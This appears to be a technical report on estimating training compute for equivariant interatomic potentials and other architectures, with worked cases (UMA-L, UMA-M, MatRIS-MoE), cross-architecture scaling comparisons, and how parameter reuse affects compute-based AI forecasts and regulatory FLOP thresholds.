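Chips often perform more operations than the training calculation requires. One cause is recomputation, which Huginn's program used to save memory. If a program runs the whole forward pass a second time, the chips do eight operations per use of a parameter instead of six. Chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed then do useful work at 30 percent of it. A paper might report either figure as "utilisation", and a compute estimate that used 40 percent would be a third higher than one that used 30 percent.

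Padding has a similar effect. *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (Koker, Kotak and Smidt, 2025) describes Nequix, a small equivariant potential. One version of the Nequix program needs every batch to be the same size, so it fills each batch with dummy atoms and edges. The chips process this padding too, although it doesn't help train the model.

Monitoring software often uses the same name for a third quantity, the share of time a chip was running anything at all. A chip can reach 100 percent on this measure while doing very little arithmetic.

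Developers can also measure operations with a profiler, a tool that records what a program does as it runs. The profiler in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, recognises common operations such as matrix multiplications and calculates their FLOP from the sizes of the matrices. It has no formula for custom routines and may count them as zero. This matters for equivariant networks because developers often write custom routines for the tensor product, the most computationally demanding step. A profiler also includes recomputed operations, because the chips perform them. If a developer profiles a few training steps and scales up the result, the estimate depends on how many neighbours the atoms in those steps had.

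### Why equivariant networks often use chips poorly

AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, because they use each number they fetch from memory in many calculations. An equivariant network also has to collect the features of each atom's neighbours from scattered places in memory, rotate them with small matrices and add up the messages. These steps involve little arithmetic for each number moved, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time.

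Structures differ widely in their numbers of atoms and edges, which causes further delays. Koker and colleagues note that if every batch holds the same number of structures, the largest ones determine how much memory the program must reserve. Most batches then leave the chip underused. They reduce the problem by limiting the number of atoms and edges in a batch instead of the number of structures. They also use routines that combine the tensor product with collecting and adding messages, so the chip doesn't have to store a large intermediate result for every edge.

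Better software can greatly reduce chip time. In *FlashCart* (2026), replacing PyTorch's tensor products and edge calculations with custom routines made the same model 23.8 times faster in a training benchmark. *TrimSO(2)* (2026) reports a speedup of about two times on both A100 and H100 chips for networks that rotate each edge to face the same way. Such routines may save some arithmetic by skipping multiplications by zero, but the parameters, the data and the reuse factor stay the same. Assuming the same utilisation before and after the *FlashCart* change would therefore give two compute estimates for one model that differ by a factor of about 24.

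### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For a typical pair, the mean would be within about 20 percent of each estimate.

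This result probably doesn't carry over to 6ND estimates for models with high reuse. Erben and colleagues call the first method "parameter-based" and give 6ND as its formula, but the estimates came from Epoch AI, which counts connections and so includes reuse. If any of the 23 models are image networks, good agreement on them would support counting connections rather than 6ND. The comparison also covers only well-documented models, and some of the agreement may be circular if developers calculated their utilisation from an operation count.

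Averaging the two estimates wouldn't solve the problem either, because if one is right and the other is 45 times too low, their geometric mean is still almost seven times too low. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed calculation when the two methods give very different results, and they mention convolutional networks as a case where the parameter count isn't enough.

### UMA-L

UMA-L, the largest of Meta's potentials, is useful for comparing estimation methods on a model with high reuse, because Wood and colleagues published both its training data and its chip time. It has 700 million parameters, all active. They pre-trained it for 2.58 million steps on batches of about 44,000 atoms, using 128 H100 chips for 25 days.

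The batches contain 1.14 × 10^11 atoms in total, so the plain rule gives

6 × 700 million × 1.14 × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Here, calculating D from the number of training steps is safer than calculating it from the size of the dataset. The five datasets contain about 32 billion atoms, but Meta showed the model some of them two or four times in each epoch, so an epoch contains about 53 billion atoms, counting repeats. Multiplying 32 billion by the number of epochs would give a D about 40 percent too low.

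During pre-training, the network processed at most 30 neighbours per atom. If it used every parameter once per neighbour, r would be 30 and training would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Wood and colleagues give a more exact figure in an appendix. With the settings of UMA-M, the medium-sized model, they count about 270 FLOP per parameter per atom for a whole training step. Dividing by six means each parameter is used 45 times per atom, or 1.5 times per neighbour. They checked the approximation by counting operations in their code.

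UMA-L uses features up to degree 6 instead of 4, but this hardly changes how often the network uses an average message weight. With 45 uses, the total is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, though it could be somewhat lower because some atoms have fewer than 30 neighbours. The gap between 30 and 45 uses alone is larger than the 30 percent error that the European Commission's guidelines allow.

In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's formula, 3κND, κ covers only the forward pass. Wood and colleagues use the same symbol for their 270, which includes the backward pass, so putting 270 into that formula would triple the estimate. Wood and colleagues also write that equivariant networks take two to three orders of magnitude more FLOP than language models of similar size, but their figure of 270 implies a factor of 45, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

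They put their pre-training budget on the order of 10^22 FLOP, which agrees with the count. This isn't strong confirmation, because they estimated the budget from earlier runs and planned it around one epoch of about 50 billion atoms. At 270 FLOP per parameter per atom, one epoch comes to 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, but the actual run lasted a little over two epochs.

The chip time gives a much higher estimate. At full speed in BF16, 128 chips would do 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 25 days. The table compares the estimates, and its last column gives the utilisation each would imply.

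| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 4.8 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| 30 uses per atom | 1.4 × 10^22 | 5% |
| 45 uses per atom | 2.1 × 10^22 | 8% |
| Chip time at typical language-model utilisation | 0.8–1.4 × 10^23 | 30–50% |
| Chip time at peak speed | 2.7 × 10^23 | 100% |

The best estimate is probably the one with 45 uses, since it rests on a count of this kind of network. If it is right, 6ND is 45 times too low, and the chip-time estimate that assumes a language model's utilisation is four to six times too high. Those two estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 170 to 290. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, so a developer who honestly followed both simple formulas could come under suspicion.

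The count doesn't appear to be too low. Even 30 percent utilisation would require an r of about 170, or nearly six uses of every parameter for each of 30 neighbours, and nothing in the network's design suggests that. A slower number format can't explain much of the low utilisation either. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done only 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP in 25 days, slightly less than the count requires.

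Low utilisation is the likelier explanation. Each chip took 0.84 seconds per step to process about 340 atoms, but the required arithmetic would have taken only 0.07 seconds at peak speed. Memory traffic, communication between chips and uneven batches could have taken up the rest of the time, and the 25 days may include interruptions. Recomputation probably also contributed, since Wood and colleagues write that they used it in training. Even if the program recomputed the whole forward pass, the chips would have performed 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP and run at 10 percent of peak, which leaves most of the time unexplained.

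After pre-training, UMA-L went through another 350,000 steps in six days on the same chips. The limit on neighbours was now 300, which in practice includes every atom within range. If atoms had about 50 neighbours on average, as in the structure Meta used for timing, this stage would add roughly a fifth to the total.

### UMA-M

About 50 million of UMA-M's 1.4 billion parameters are active for any one structure. Wood and colleagues pre-trained the model for 2.08 million steps of 44,000 atoms each, or 9.2 × 10^10 atoms in total. The compute estimate depends heavily on which parameters one counts and whether one includes reuse.

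| Parameters counted | Uses per atom | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| All | 1 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| Active | 45 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| All | 45 | 3.5 × 10^22 |

The third row is correct. The second is only 1.6 times too low, because its two errors nearly cancel. An analyst who corrected just one of them would get an estimate either 45 times too low or 28 times too high.

Estimating compute from chip time is even less accurate here than for UMA-L. Meta used 128 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, for 14 days. At full speed they would have done 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is 0.8 percent. Assuming 40 percent utilisation would give 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about fifty times too high.

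Comparing the two models suggests why. UMA-L needs 14 times as many operations per step as UMA-M, but each step took only about 44 percent longer, so most of UMA-M's time must have gone on something other than the required arithmetic. Some of it may have gone on communication. After each step, the chips have to exchange gradients for all 1.4 billion stored parameters, although the arithmetic depends mainly on the 50 million active ones. UMA-M's matrices are also smaller, which makes it harder to keep a chip busy.

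The second stage of training covered about a quarter as many atoms as pre-training but used more compute per atom, because the model calculated forces from the energy, which doubles the operations per use, and the limit on neighbours was again 300. With 50 neighbours per atom, training would take about 900 FLOP per parameter per atom instead of 270. The stage would then take 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly as much as pre-training, bringing the total to about 2.3 × 10^21. Meta used twice as many chips for this stage as for pre-training, also for 14 days.

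### An 11.5-billion-parameter potential on a supercomputer

Zhou and colleagues measured the operations for a much larger potential, MatRIS-MoE. Like GemNet-OC, it represents direction through distances and angles. It is a mixture of experts with 11.5 billion parameters, 2.9 billion of them active. They tested it on two Chinese supercomputers, where they fully trained only a smaller version with 1.1 billion parameters and ran the largest for 1,000 steps to measure its speed.

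PyTorch's profiler counted 2.97 × 10^21 FLOP for those 1,000 steps, which is more than the estimate for all of UMA-M's training. On the supercomputer CNIS, which has about 45,000 accelerator chips, the test took roughly 65 minutes, including nearly 18 minutes of start-up. Utilisation was 26 percent of peak speed over the whole test and 36 percent once training was under way. Start-up took more than a quarter of the chip time here, but it would hardly matter in a run of several weeks.

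These percentages are far higher than UMA-L's 8 percent because they are measured against the chip's peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic. A CNIS chip's peak is 65.5 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 470 trillion with 16-bit. Measured against the 16-bit peak, utilisation over the whole test would be under 4 percent. Each chip averaged about 17 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 78 trillion for each H100 that trained UMA-L.

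Zhou and colleagues also redesigned the model to suit the hardware. They replaced the earlier version's attention, whose operation count grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, with standard attention, whose count grows with the square of that number. They did this partly to represent more complex interactions and partly because chips handle standard attention's large matrix multiplications more efficiently. Such a change raises both the operation count and the utilisation, so the count rises more than the training time. They then improved the software, which tripled the model's speed on CNIS and made it five times faster on the other machine, LineShine.

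The measured total doesn't give a reliable number of operations per parameter because the reported amounts of data conflict. Zhou and colleagues report that the 1,000 steps processed 30 million structures, or 30,000 per step. But the largest batch they report on CNIS is about 4,000, and their speed measurements for the 11.5-billion-parameter model imply a batch of only about 2,200. The operations per structure could therefore differ by a factor of more than 13, even if the profiler's total is accurate.

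The same uncertainty affects any estimate for a full training run. One pass through all 473 million structures would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the figure of 30 million is right, and about 6 × 10^23 if the batches held 2,200. Even at the higher estimate, the model would need about 16 passes to reach 10^25 FLOP.

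## Whether equal compute means equal capability across architectures

A FLOP threshold treats models trained with the same number of operations alike, whatever their architectures. This makes sense if the same compute yields about the same performance in each architecture. Models of physical systems, such as interatomic potentials, are well suited to testing this because researchers can train an equivariant network and an ordinary one on identical data and compare their losses.

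If one architecture's loss is lower than another's by the same factor at every compute budget, its advantage is equivalent to a roughly fixed multiple of compute, and a single number could correct for it. If its loss also falls faster as compute grows, the gap widens and no single correction works. On a plot of loss against compute with logarithmic scales, the two architectures' lines are parallel in the first case and have different slopes in the second.

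### Four networks with four slopes

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found different slopes. They trained the four networks for which they had measured κ (operations per parameter in the forward pass) on 34 million neutral molecules and tested them on 27,000 others. For each architecture, they fixed the number of layers and widened the network step by step until it filled the memory of one A100 chip.

For each compute budget, they took the lowest loss that any size of the network had reached, and fitted the curve

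L = F × C^(−γ)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and F and γ (gamma) are constants for each architecture. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−γ), so the loss falls faster when γ is larger. The last two columns of the table come from the fitted curves.

| Network | Largest model (million parameters) | γ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Loss at 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
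| Unconstrained | 79 | 0.142 | 28% | 0.38 |
| EGNN | 63 | 0.173 | 33% | 0.26 |
| GemNet-OC | 8.3 | 0.255 | 44% | 0.10 |
| eSEN | 3.7 | 0.403 | 60% | 0.057 |

Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and less than six times as much for eSEN. At 5 × 10^17 FLOP, the unconstrained network's loss is nearly seven times eSEN's, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. The ranking also depends on the compute budget, since GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN below about 10^16 FLOP.

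Equivariant networks tend to use chips inefficiently, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the curves against training time on identical chips. The architectures ranked in the same order. Raising eSEN's maximum degree from 2 to 4 also steepened its curve, which suggests that the finer description of direction matters, not only other differences between the four designs.

They also tried to give the unconstrained network the benefits of symmetry without changing its architecture. Training it on rotated copies of the molecules, at six times the compute, left γ unchanged. Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations of each molecule lowered the loss only slightly.

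The main runs passed through the data once, but developers of potentials often repeat their data. To test whether this mattered, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 percent of the molecules for 100 epochs. eSEN's exponent stayed the same. The unconstrained network's exponent stayed the same only when they rotated the molecules at random during training. Without the rotations, the network began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The slopes also still differed greatly on a more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

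The scale of the experiments is a more serious limit. The main runs used at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, two million times less than the EU's threshold. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN), but they come from resampling the same runs, so they can't show whether a better unconstrained network would have had a steeper curve.

### Two transformers and a constant gap

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and de Haan, 2025) compared two networks that were much more alike, an ordinary transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer. The latter has the same basic design but stores some of its features as 16-component geometric quantities that change consistently when the whole scene rotates or shifts. Training takes about 61 operations per parameter per token for this network and six for the ordinary one, so its reuse factor is about ten. Brehmer and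 colleagues counted this reuse when they matched the two for compute.

The task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. A simulator produced 400,000 short scenes, each with three to ten objects whose surfaces were made of small flat faces. The networks treated each face as a token. They received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted the positions at the next.

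Between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every budget. On the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer needs roughly ten to twenty times as much compute to match the equivariant one. This advantage shows no sign of growing with compute. The scaling exponents, whose confidence intervals overlap, were 0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the ordinary one, so ten times the compute would lower their losses by 42 and 46 percent respectively.

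A common alternative to building in a symmetry is data augmentation, or training on rotated or shifted copies of the examples. Brehmer and colleagues tested it by fixing compute at 10^18 FLOP and varying the number of distinct tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. On small datasets, which the networks went through thousands of times, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one. On the largest dataset, which they went through once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer remained more accurate at the same compute.

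The comparison might look different in chip hours. The equivariant transformer ran many small operations that left the chips idle, and training times for models with the same FLOP count differed by as much as a factor of ten. A slowdown of that size would cancel most of a 10- to 20-fold compute advantage. Brehmer and colleagues still preferred to compare models by FLOP because they expect better software to narrow the speed gap.

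### Unconstrained potentials that match equivariant ones

Since 2024, several potentials without built-in rotational symmetry have matched or beaten leading equivariant ones. Qu and Krishnapriyan argued that built-in constraints would limit potentials as they grew, and built EScAIP, a network based on attention, which chips handle efficiently. On the test set of a large collection of catalyst structures, EScAIP with 146 million parameters had an average force error of 13.2 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 13.8 for the better of two 153-million-parameter models of EquiformerV2, a leading equivariant network.

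EScAIP also processed about nine times as many training examples per second on the same type of chip. Its design doesn't guarantee that the forces it predicts rotate with the atoms, but after training they did so almost exactly.

Qu and Krishnapriyan also questioned the value of high degrees. Raising the maximum degree of EquiformerV2 adds parameters as well as directional detail, and earlier comparisons hadn't separated the two effects. When they compared versions with maximum degrees of 2, 4 and 6 and about the same number of parameters, many of the lower-degree ones did about as well as the version with degree 6. But versions of these networks with equal parameters can use different amounts of FLOP, so the result doesn't directly test how they perform at equal compute.

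*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) compares a plain transformer with a billion parameters to an eSEN model with 6 million, at equal training FLOP and on the same four million molecules. The transformer has no graph of neighbours and no built-in geometry, yet its errors on energies and forces were competitive with eSEN's. Judged by parameter count, the transformer would look about 170 times larger, although both models took the same compute to train.

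The transformer needed only about as much compute as eSEN, which is hard to reconcile with the slopes that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, even though they took their molecules from the same collection. Their curves imply that the unconstrained network would need more than half a million times as much compute to match eSEN's loss at 5 × 10^17 FLOP, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond their data.

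*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) scaled another attention-based network, PET, to 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a test of how well models identify stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On a set of small molecules, a PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. The PET model needed three times as many epochs, but Bigi and colleagues think the two models took about the same compute to train. They inferred this from how fast the finished models run, because they had no training times for eSEN.

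PET's size comes partly from where its developers put the parameters. A structure typically has 30 to 50 times as many edges as atoms, so a parameter that acts once per atom adds far less computation than one that acts once per edge. Bigi and colleagues made the vectors for atoms four times as long as those for edges, which added many parameters but almost no training time.

Even these networks have some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues estimate that a network would need examples of an atom's surroundings in about 20,000 orientations to learn how rotation affects them, which is feasible with a large dataset. Learning that the order of 30 neighbours doesn't matter would take 30 factorial examples, or about 10^32. Nearly all modern potentials therefore treat reordered atoms identically by design, so the dispute is mostly about rotation.

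### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used one with five message-passing layers, because adding more made it less accurate. They also tried plain transformers but found them unstable to train at larger sizes. EScAIP, PET and the billion-parameter transformer all rely on attention, so the exponent of 0.142 may describe one weak design rather than unconstrained networks in general. Building in more features that rotate with the input also doesn't always give a larger exponent. GemNet-OC's features don't rotate, yet its loss fell faster than that of EGNN, which stores vectors that do.

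The tasks also differ. Brehmer and colleagues made both their networks move each object as a rigid whole, so even the ordinary transformer had some physics built in, which may have narrowed the gap. They also measured squared errors, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's loss formula doesn't square them. An exponent of 0.27 for a squared error corresponds to about 0.13 for the error itself, so the exponents can be compared within each study but not between the two.

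Which architecture performs better can depend on the compute budget, because scaling curves with different slopes can cross. A match at one budget, like the one between eSEN and the billion-parameter transformer, doesn't show which network would improve faster with ten times the compute. An ordinary network also has to learn the symmetry from its data, which may hold it back less in a long training run than in the short runs used to fit scaling curves.

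Counting in chip hours generally favours unconstrained networks, because they keep chips busier. EScAIP's ninefold speed advantage and the rough equality between PET and eSEN are both comparisons of this kind. But the choice of measure can't explain everything, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking by FLOP and by training time. A developer choosing a network would care more about chip hours, which determine the bill. For a FLOP threshold, the relevant comparisons are at equal FLOP, and their results range from no clear difference to a difference that grows with compute.

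### Extra parameters at almost no extra compute

Two versions of one architecture can also perform differently with the same compute. Wood and colleagues compared ordinary versions of their potential with versions with eight linear experts, which add many stored parameters but very little arithmetic.

Researchers trained models of several sizes at each of a series of budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, giving the smaller models more data so that each run used the full budget, and then picked the best size at each budget. The versions with experts reached the same loss with about 2.5 times fewer active parameters than the versions without them. If both versions trained on the same number of atoms, the one with experts would need about 2.5 times less compute.

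This advantage faded as the models grew. In a model with 700 million active parameters and 5.6 billion in total, the experts improved the loss only marginally. Wood and colleagues suspect that the amount of data limits both versions at this size. Adding more experts also brought diminishing returns. In their smallest model, going from one expert to eight helped considerably, going to 32 helped a little more, and 128 were hardly better than 32. A correction that treated every model with experts as 2.5 times more efficient would therefore overrate the largest ones.

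Repeating data can also weaken the link between compute and performance, because each further epoch adds compute whether or not the model improves. Wood and colleagues found that too many epochs led to overfitting and moved their results off the scaling curve, so they limited training to two or three epochs.

### Looped language models at equal parameters and equal compute

Whether looping appears to improve language models depends on what the comparison holds equal. The looped model in *Closing the Loop*, for example, outperformed an ordinary model with the same number of parameters but did worse than one that used the same compute.

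Schwethelm and colleagues' looped model with 410 million parameters performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. This helps when memory is limited, but on the same training text the looped model needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the ordinary model it matches in performance.

The Huginn experiment compared two versions with the same number of parameters, but the looped version used more than seven times as much compute as the single-pass version. An ordinary model with that much compute would probably also have done better than the single-pass version, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

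Looped models trained with the same compute can also differ in capability, as Xiong and colleagues' four-loop and eight-loop versions did. Counting the loops gives the right number of operations, but a looped model above a threshold may still be less capable than an ordinary model trained with the same number of operations.

### What the losses measure

Most of this evidence concerns errors in predicted energies, forces and positions, and a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, even for simulations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the accuracy of models that predict forces directly, as theirs do, doesn't always carry over to physical tasks. Bigi and colleagues found that such models often did worse in practice than models that derive forces from the energy, even when their test errors were equal or lower.

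Symmetry can also change a simulation in ways that barely affect the average error. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium in a cubic crystal form that is unstable at low temperature. In an equivariant model, the forces in the perfect crystal cancel exactly, so the atoms stay where they are. PET's small asymmetries push the crystal into a different, more stable form. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the researcher wants to study the cubic form or find a stable one.

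The link to wider abilities is weaker still. If ten times the compute cut an interatomic potential's loss by 60 percent, the potential would simulate molecules more accurately, but it still couldn't write a sentence or a computer program. The experiments with looped models are more relevant to a law on general-purpose AI, but they involve models of at most a few billion parameters, and several measure only next-word prediction.

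## Forecasts that rest on compute

Forecasters use training compute to predict when AI will reach some level of ability and how many models will pass a given number of FLOP. The number of operations per parameter affects both kinds of forecast, but not always in the same direction.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, which would affect the economy enough to raise world growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra looked to biology for a guide. The human brain does perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and Cotra assumed that the model would need about ten times as many, to allow for cruder design. Most of the estimates then use the formula

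C = F × H × K × N^α

F is the number of operations the model does per second when it runs at human speed, and N is its number of parameters. K × N^α is the number of training examples, where K is a constant and α is about 0.8, so larger models need more data. H is the "effective horizon", or the length of each example in seconds. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes the effective horizon as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

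Cotra estimated N by dividing F by a typical ratio of operations to parameters. Existing networks did roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter in a forward pass, and a model working at human speed might need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

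Each use of a parameter takes two operations, so 1 to 100 operations per parameter per pass corresponds to a reuse factor between 0.5 and 50. That range covers dense language models and the equivariant networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured. Cotra noted that higher ratios occurred mainly in pure image networks, and considered those networks a poor guide to transformative AI.

More reuse lowers the compute estimate here, whereas it raises estimates for existing models. Cotra fixed the operations per second first, so a higher ratio of operations to parameters means fewer parameters, which need less data. Raising the ratio tenfold would cut training compute by a factor of about six. Across the whole range from 0.1 to 1,000, the estimate changes about 1,600-fold.

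### The genome anchor

Cotra worked out six versions of the estimate, called anchors, and gave each a probability. Three use the ratio just described and differ only in their horizons, whose medians are about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a brain performs by the age of 32, and the evolution anchor starts from the number performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Neither of these two uses model size. The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor.

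| Anchor | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10^14 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10^14 | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | – | 10^41 | 10% |

(The remaining 10 percent is for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.)

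The genome anchor assumes the same 10^16 operations per second as the neural-network anchors but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched among small genomes that coded for large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations a second. At one forward pass a second, r would be nearly 7 million, whereas the image networks described earlier use a parameter at most a few hundred times per image on average.

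Replacing 3 × 10^14 parameters with 750 million cuts N by a factor of 400,000. With an exponent of 0.8, that reduces the data, and therefore the compute, by a factor of about 30,000. The medians for the long-horizon and genome anchors differ by almost exactly this factor. The match is partly luck, because the genome anchor also has horizons about five times longer and the medians come from wide distributions.

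Cotra doubted that researchers could build such a network quickly. They can build an ordinary network with little knowledge of how the brain works, but one with a million times fewer parameters would be closer to a conventional program, and they would have to design much more of its behaviour by hand. If good results were easy to get with so few parameters, researchers would probably have done it already to save compute. It was also unclear whether the usual training methods could find a good solution among such networks, or how much data they would need.

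Cotra found it more plausible to read the genome anchor as a guide to how many long training examples an ordinary network would need. There was evidence against even that reading. A mouse has about as much genetic information as a human, so by the same logic a model that could learn new video games as well as a person might have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to make models that could learn such complex skills quickly.

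Looped language models are a small test of whether reuse can replace parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped model did worse than an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but its r was only about 2.5, so the result is weak evidence about models with an r in the millions.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation that draws on Cotra's, assumes about 10 operations per parameter in a forward pass. It equates one second of brain activity with 10^13 to 10^17 operations, which gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. It then estimates training compute as roughly N × D, leaving out the factor of 10. A network that did 10 operations per parameter would need 30 × N × D, counting the backward pass. This omission is tolerable because the estimated model sizes themselves span a factor of 10,000.

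The link between model size and data is just as uncertain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* scales data with parameter count raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, while Cotra uses about 0.8. Over that range, cutting the parameters by a factor of 400,000 would reduce the data by a factor of between about 630 and 400,000.

### What moved the date

Cotra's report estimated that transformative AI would most likely arrive around the 2050s, and in 2022 Cotra revised the date to about 2040. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the report's assumptions with later developments. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it improved by about 200 percent a year.

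Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. According to Astral Codex Ten, progress on that task was slow because researchers had already found the easy improvements. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

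This mattered more than the number of parameters, as a simple calculation shows. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, or 100 billion times as much. Effective compute would grow that much in about 20 years at 3.6 times a year, and in about 11 years at 10.7 times a year. Cotra's full model gave a later date than this constant growth would. Changing the ratio of operations to parameters by a factor of ten would move the date by about a year and a half at the slower rate and by less than ten months at the faster one. Even the gap between the genome and long-horizon anchors is only about eight years at the slower rate and four and a half at the faster one.

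Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the original forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

Some critics had objected to the report on other grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this had not happened as of early 2026. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs, mainly the falling price of computation, and also pointed out how little evidence there was for the figure on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model's forecasts were too certain because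 it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

Newer forecasts often avoid guessing a parameter count. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra predicts progress from "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Cotra gives a 10 percent chance that AI will be doing all AI research, with no humans needed, by the end of 2026.

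Some of these forecasts still depend on compute. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. If the compute estimates behind such a forecast were all too low by the same factor, the error should mostly cancel, because it would lower both the compute required and the starting point.

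### Counting models above a line

FLOP thresholds require a forecast of compute itself. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. The regression published alongside this figure gives 4.7, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The data cover 428 models that were, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best of their time.

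The published list, which runs to September 2025, has three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26, GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 and Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the total would reach 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. For 2030, its conservative scenario gives 61 models and its aggressive one 528.

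Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in the run's chips by computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assigns the year's other models smaller amounts of compute, following the pattern of past years, and counts how many exceed the FLOP threshold. This method doesn't require the architecture or parameter count of future models, so the reuse factor can affect the result only through the compute estimates for past models.

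The choice of which models to count makes more difference. Epoch AI counted a model and the versions its developer later made from it as one, and it left out models that weren't notable. When it made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. Almost every model near the top of the range is notable, so leaving out the rest changes the count much less there.

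If every estimate were ten times too low, a count of models above 10^26 FLOP would really be a count of those above 10^27. In the same projection, Epoch AI expects a little over 100 models above 10^27 by 2030, so the count for that year would fall by roughly half.

### How wrong an estimate may be

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how much it trusts them. It expects the true value to fall within these bands 90 percent of the time:

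| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the compute, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 | A further detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | The chips or the training time have to be guessed |

The bands widen by half a power of ten at a time, so the widest allows for an error of a factor of 31, or about 10^1.5, in either direction. GPT-4 is in that band because its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the training time. The true value could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both 10^25 and 10^26. A model estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4, would still be above 10^26 if the estimate were three times too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

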